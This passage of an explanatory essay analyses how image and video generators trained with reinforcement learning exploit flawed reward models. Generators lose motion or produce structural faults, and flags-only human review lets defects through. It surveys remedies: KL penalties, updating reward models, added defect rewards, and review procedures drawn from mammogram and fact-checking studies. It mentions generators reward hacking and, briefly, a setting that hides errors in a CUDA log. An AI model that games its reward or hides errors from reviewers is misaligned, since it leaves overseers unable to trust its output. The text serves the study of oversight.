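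A stronger penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the generator slows training against both vanishing objects and impossible falls, so the team keeps more vanishing objects and still barely reduces falls. The usual penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the old and new generators, from the expected reward. The ideal solution multiplies each video's old probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward / β). With the deductions from the running example and β at 0.5, the odds of a vanishing object relative to a clean clip drop to 18% of their old value, while the odds of an impossible fall drop only to 70%. With β at 2, the figures are 65% and 91%.

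A KL penalty can be worthwhile because it limits how far a generator can exploit a bad score. In *Wan-R1*, a moderate penalty raised exact matches from 62.5% to 66.7%. But that test used a reward based on the known solution, so it doesn't show that a penalty can compensate for a poor judge.

### Anchoring to real video and updating the reward model

Real video is a more promising anchor because it contains no impossible falls. Training that keeps the generator close to real footage can help prevent such falls even if no reviewer has ever recorded one, but it may be too weak on its own. The fixed-reward run in which motion dropped from 68 to 28 already included ordinary training on real video. Without that training, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

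Su and colleagues therefore updated the reward model about ten times for each generator update, using the generator's latest videos. They also trained the reward model on pairs of better and worse real videos, so that it learned to judge quality and not just whether a video was real. The generator gained nothing from scoring above a matching real video, and a further term kept its videos similar to real ones in the features the reward model used.

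| Training | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Fixed reward, 1,000 steps | 27.8 | 64.2 |
| Updated reward without the added limits, 300 steps | 89.7 | 63.8 |
| Updated reward without the added limits, 750 steps | 19.4 | 62.1 |
| Full system, 600 steps | 86.7 | 64.4 |

The middle rows suggest that updating the reward model is not enough on its own. Without the limits on the score and features, the generator's videos first gained motion and then lost almost all of it, even though the reward model kept changing. The full system avoided this and had the best average over the six measures, but its image quality still ended below that of the untrained generator. Its physics score on a second benchmark rose only from 60.0 to 61.0, which is little evidence that anchoring to real video would remove impossible falls.

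Updating a reward model solves a different problem from the one that flags-only review creates. The fixed reward model failed because it had no training examples like the generator's new videos. A reward model trained on flags-only labels has many examples of impossible falls, but most are labelled clean. Collecting more labels the same way after each round would reinforce the mistake. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a generator and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots.

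### Adding a reward for a known defect

If a team knows what its reward misses, it can add another reward for it. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) did this for still images in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an image generator with several existing rewards, separately and in one combination. Every version produced structural faults such as duplicated limbs, badly bent tennis rackets or a human body merged with a bear's head. On 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty and one fault-free image, existing rewards scored the fault-free image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

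The team then used about 200 labelled images to refine the instructions for a multimodal language model that looks for these faults. The model's accuracy on the pairs was 0.80. Adding its score to a reward based on human preferences raised the generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The realism score is an imperfect measure of structural faults, because it had already risen from 0.36 to 0.45 with the preference reward alone, even though Hong and colleagues describe the images from that training as full of faults.

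The motion-aware reward for video editing adds examples and also takes in data about changes between frames, which the original reward model made little use of. In 100 comparisons, people chose between clips, some of which had suppressed or faked motion. When a comparison included a tampered clip, the new reward matched the majority's choice 87% of the time. An existing score for motion quality matched it only 23% of the time, so it usually rated the tampered clip higher. On the subtlest kind of tampering, the reward model scored 90% when trained with the motion data and 47% without it. When the generator was trained against the new reward, motion stayed near its original level.

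Both remedies began with someone noticing the fault. Hong and colleagues needed images with labelled artifacts, and the video-editing researchers already suspected that motion was disappearing. A team whose flags rarely catch impossible falls has little reason to build a reward for realistic gravity, and few examples to train it on. Software could check a falling ball's speed against the laws of physics without labels, but someone would still have to think of checking for that error.

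### Correcting for what reviewers could not see

Lang and colleagues propose a training method that accounts for evaluators' limited view. It models what evaluators saw and believed, rather than assuming they saw everything, and looks for a true return that would explain their choices. In four small simulated settings, ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

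The correction fails when two different goals would lead to identical feedback. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without the setting that hides errors, so no amount of feedback shows whether the person would object to that setting. Similarly, if a kind of video defect is never flagged, reviewers who watch only flagged segments will give the same labels whether or not they mind it, so even a correct model of their behaviour can't reveal their preference.

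Some labels therefore have to come from unflagged footage. Lang and colleagues mention the option of mixing a few judgements based on full observation, which are harder to obtain, with many easier ones based on partial observation. How much the fully observed judgements help depends on their weight in training. If reviewers also watch a random tenth of the unflagged footage and recognise 60% of the defects there, the share of impossible falls they record rises only from 18% to 22.8%, and five rounds of training leave 109 impossible falls instead of 125.

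If each defect found in that tenth counts ten times, to represent the unwatched footage, the effective share rises to 66% and only 27 falls remain. This assumes that training responds to the weights as it did to the original labels. In the first round, though, reviewers would find only about ten falls in the unflagged sample, and a reward model could easily learn something irrelevant from so few examples, such as to penalize the room where three of them happened.

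## Review procedures that keep unflagged footage in view

Ten falls are too few to train on. To find more in the same footage, reviewers can play a larger share of the unflagged segments (w in the formula from the first section) or get better at recognising the defects in them (u). Researchers have tested several ways to reduce people's reliance on an automated aid, mostly with mammograms, text or tables. Many help people judge flags but do little to help them find what the aid missed.

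### Searching before the flags appear

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the psychologist Melina Kunar tested whether people find more cancers when computer marks appear only after they have searched an image themselves. Twenty people without medical training looked for cancers in 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement. One hundred of the images contained a cancer. Of these cancers, 60 had a mark in the right place, 20 had a mark elsewhere in the image, and 20 had no mark. A quarter of the images without cancer also had a mark.

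People missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were on the screen from the start. They missed 21% when they answered once without the marks and again after seeing them, and false alarms did not change significantly. The whole improvement came from images with a misplaced mark. With the two-answer procedure, people missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11%, compared with 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. The miss rate did not differ significantly for cancers with no mark, which are the closest match to an unflagged defect.

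Even the gain on misplaced marks is doubtful, because participants answered only "present" or "absent" and did not point to the cancer. Someone who had missed the cancer could see a mark on healthy tissue, change their answer to "present" and be scored as correct. Kunar thinks people trusted the marks in this way, because their second look lasted about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first. A video reviewer who did the same would label a good segment as defective and still miss the real defect.

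Searching before the flags appear could also make people careless. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of an image on their first search when they knew marks would follow. Her own results don't rule this out, because she compared late marks with early marks, not with no marks at all. A video team could reduce the risk by withholding flags on some randomly chosen videos, so that reviewers know the first search may be the only one.

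In another experiment, 19 people could choose whether to see the marks after giving their first answer. They asked to see the marks on 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when marks appeared automatically, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. If video reviewers behaved similarly, those given a "show flags" button would miss some of the defects that the flagging model had caught.

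### Warnings and wording

A warning takes much less effort than a second search. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments with 40 people each. Half the participants read that the computer's marks were helpful, and the other half read a warning. A mild warning that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly had no effect.

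A stronger warning said that the marks were often wrong and told people to ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read this warning missed fewer cancers in images with misplaced marks and raised fewer false alarms on marked images that had no cancer. When only a tenth contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. None of the warnings helped people find cancers that had no mark. Similarly, Skitka's training for cockpit monitors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

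The strong warning did not measurably reduce detection of correctly marked cancers, so people evidently kept using the marks they had been told to ignore. A team can therefore probably warn reviewers without losing much of the benefit of flags. The size of the warning's effect is uncertain because the comparison group had read praise for the marks, which may account for part of the difference.

An aid's messages can also affect how much people miss. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 people searched mammograms with a text message beside the image instead of a mark on it. Some saw a message only when the software suspected a cancer. Others saw one on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software suspected nothing. People missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the gap in misses between cancers the software had caught and those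 it had not was wider. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest missed the fewest.

On a video timeline, this suggests leaving unflagged segments blank or marking them "not yet watched" instead of colouring them green. In the running example, a green stretch would be right about 98.8% of the time, so reviewers would find it hard to distrust. The evidence on exact wording is weaker. One group missed more of the cancers labelled "Cancer Likely" than of those with no message, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

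The messages in the mammogram experiments also gave no location, so people had to search the whole image. A video team could copy this by flagging a clip without giving the time of the suspected defect, so reviewers couldn't jump straight to it. That might be practical for ten-second clips, but on a ten-minute video it would lose much of the time that flagging saves. People in the mammogram experiments still relied too much on the messages.

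### Evidence instead of a verdict

A flag can come with a verdict, such as "the cup vanishes, 92% confident", or only with evidence, such as the frames before and after. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a similar choice with text at Google DeepMind. People judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini were factually accurate. A model with a search engine had already judged all 1,918 sentences. It judged 87.7% of them correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which it was least confident.

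The team compared ten conditions, each with about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the model's output. The table shows people's accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences for three of the conditions.

| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
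| The same, plus reasoning and a judgement | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the model's accuracy.) Quotes helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and judgement helped more when the model was right, but people also accepted many of its mistakes.

Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. They did not over-rely on the model, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. They had at least twice as much to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suggest they may have ignored it. The opposing arguments may therefore have reduced over-reliance only because people stopped using the aid.

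For video, the results support showing reviewers the relevant frames and letting them decide what is wrong. This could reduce commission errors, but it would not direct reviewers to unflagged segments. Review would probably also take longer, since every form of help increased the time per sentence. The benefit may fade with practice. In a later round with more experienced raters, quotes no longer helped, and showing the model's reasoning, judgement and confidence lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

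The team got the study's best result by accepting the model's confident judgements and using the majority answer from people, who had quotes to help them, on the 280 difficult sentences. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, although people checked only 15% of the sentences.

This division of work resembles flags-only review and has the same weakness. The published percentages imply that the model made about 125 mistakes in the 1,638 sentences that people did not check, roughly three quarters of all the mistakes that remained. Jain and colleagues could count the mistakes in the unchecked sentences only because trained raters had labelled every sentence.

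### Effort and pay

Reviewers may also let a defect pass because recording it is too much work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the workers could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to type the correct one.

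Workers who had to type a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. The *Harvard Data Science Review* has since published *Bias in the Loop*.

Video labelling often has the same imbalance. The software fills in the type and the start and end times for a flagged defect, but reviewers have to enter an unflagged one on an empty form. A single key for "something is wrong here" would make unflagged defects easier to report, and another person could add the details. Reviewers would probably also make more false marks. If they played all 17,300 unflagged segments in the running example and wrongly marked 1% of the clean ones, the team would get 171 false marks and 120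 correct ones. A second person could check all 291 in about 20 minutes.

Paying for accuracy had little effect in either study. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top tenth, but this did not improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues offered an extra hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, and people still over-relied on the model's judgements. Neither bonus rewarded people for finding what an aid had missed. A payment for each confirmed unflagged defect would do that directly. In the running example, it would have to exceed $3.20 to cover the time the reviewer spends viewing footage and labelling the defect. No study found so far has tested such a payment.

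The choice of reviewers may matter more. About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those with a less favourable view of it caught more errors. This is a correlation, so making reviewers more sceptical might not make them more accurate. It made no lasting difference whether the first three figures the workers saw were all right or all wrong. That weakens the case for showing new reviewers a flagging model's failures first, which the study of cooking videos suggested.

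Some errors are hard to recognise. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A video reviewer who doesn't know how a liquid should move may likewise accept an impossible splash, even if reporting it is easy.

### Required playback and required answers

Software can block submission of a review until the whole video has played and the reviewer has answered every question, as Anoki's does for its 15-second ads. Required playback raises w to 1 but has no direct effect on u, because a reviewer can still read email or keep thinking about the last flag while the video plays.

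In the running example, attentive reviewers find 120 defects in the 19 hours of unflagged footage, while bored reviewers, who recognise only 20% of the defects in it, find 40. Attentive reviewers who play just a quarter of the footage find 30 in less than five hours. Requiring reviewers to play everything can therefore add many hours of work and find only a few more defects.

Requiring reviewers to answer a question doesn't guarantee that they search the footage. In Kunar's experiment, participants had to answer a second time on every image and typically did so after half a second. A specific question may work better. Anoki's reviewers reported script problems in ads where the model had found none. A video team could stop playback every minute and ask reviewers whether anything had vanished, merged or fallen the wrong way.

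Results from Beck and colleagues suggest that reviewers will lean toward "no" if "no" takes one click and "yes" opens a long form. Filling in "no defect" in advance would be worse, since it resembles the "Cancer Absent" message. Planted errors can show whether reviewers are watching the footage or just clicking through.

### One reviewer with flags, another without

A team can also have one reviewer use the flags and a second watch the video without them, then combine their findings. British breast screening uses two readers for each mammogram and sends disagreements to arbitration. *The optimal use of computer aided detection* cites an earlier experiment in which two people missed fewer rare cancers than one, whether they worked together or separately. In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than people working alone, but both partners had the aid. A second person may help more when working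 without it.

Suppose the reviewer with flags watches only the 2,700 flagged segments and recognises 90% of the defects there, while the blind reviewer watches all 20,000 segments and recognises 60%. If the two reviewers miss flagged defects independently, together they find 768 of the 800. The blind reviewer also finds 120 of the 200 unflagged defects, which brings the total to 888, compared with 720 for flags-only review. The combined figure is probably too high, because the reviewers' misses are likely to overlap more than independence implies.

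If the team kept only the finds that both reviewers agreed on, it would lose all 120 finds in unflagged segments, because only one person watched those segments. A third person should therefore judge the disagreements without knowing which segments the model flagged. If the blind reviewer wrongly marks 1% of clean segments, there will be about 650 disagreements, which take around 45 minutes to watch.

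Patterson and Kunar describe another arrangement from breast screening, in which a person and an AI system each read the image and a second person reads it only if the two readings differ. For video, one reviewer would watch without seeing the flags, software would compare that reviewer's marks with the flags, and another person would watch the segments where they differed. Someone still has to watch the whole video, but not every flag needs a second reviewer.

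### What a second look costs

The table compares the procedures for the example batch, which contains about 22 hours of footage. Flags-only review takes three hours of viewing.

| Procedure | Main protection | Evidence on video | Hours of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, flags second | Flags cannot steer the first search | Studies of teaching videos and deepfakes used this order but did not compare it with others | 25 |
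| Strong warning | Fewer wrong flags accepted | No test found | 3 |
| No "clean" message | A missing flag looks less like a verdict | No test found | 3 |
| Evidence without a verdict | Fewer wrong flags accepted | No test found | 3, plus time to study the evidence |
| One-key marking | Reviewers report more of what they notice | No test found | 3, plus checks of the marks |
| Required playback and answers | Reviewers cannot skip footage | One company's 15-second ads, without a comparison group | 22 |
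| One reviewer with flags, one blind | One person searches without the flags | Anoki compared reviews with and without flags but did not test combining them | 25, plus disagreements |

The procedures that keep viewing time at about three hours leave unflagged segments unwatched unless reviewers choose to play them. The others require someone to play all the footage, which largely defeats the purpose of flags for a team that only needs a quick verdict on each video.

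The added viewing time matters less for a team that needs detailed labels, because viewing is then only part of the work. If each recorded defect takes two minutes to label, flags-only review takes 27 hours, including 24 to label 720 defects. Searching the full batch first and then checking the flags takes 53 hours, including 28 to label 840 defects. Total working time roughly doubles, although viewing time rises from 3 hours to 25.

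Reviewing only part of the unflagged footage keeps more of the savings. But if the team picks segments at random, each hour of viewing finds the same number of defects on average, so each defect costs about $3.20 to find however much they watch. If finding a defect is worth more than that, all of the unflagged footage is worth watching for defects; otherwise, none of it is. A short random review is useful mainly for checking how well the flagging model works.

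To find more missed defects per hour, the team needs some idea of where they are, which suspicion scores provide. In the running example, the 5,850 unflagged segments with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 contain 150 defects, and each find costs $1.44. The 11,450 segments with lower scores contain 50 defects, and each find costs $8.48. If each missed defect costs the team $5, watching only the higher-scoring group saves $320 after paying the reviewers, while watching all the unflagged footage saves $216.

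But a threshold of 0.3 would have flagged the same 5,850 segments, and reviewers might recognise more of the defects if they saw those flags. Scores also don't help with defects that score as low as clean footage.

Once random checks have revealed a weakness, choosing segments by the content of the videos can work better than choosing at random. Suppose the checks suggest that the model misses falls, and the team selects unflagged segments whose prompts mention something dropped, thrown or spilled. These 1,730 segments make up a tenth of the unflagged footage and contain 120 of the 160 unflagged falls. Reviewers who recognise 60% of those 120 falls find 72 in just under two hours, at about 53 cents per fall found. Defects are also more common in this selection, at about 7% of segments, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert.

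Watching this selection and the flagged segments takes less than five hours and finds 792 defects, compared with 840 for full viewing plus flags. The selection leaves out the other 40 falls, all 40 unflagged vanishing objects and any kind of defect that nobody has thought to look for, so the team still needs random checks of the remaining footage.
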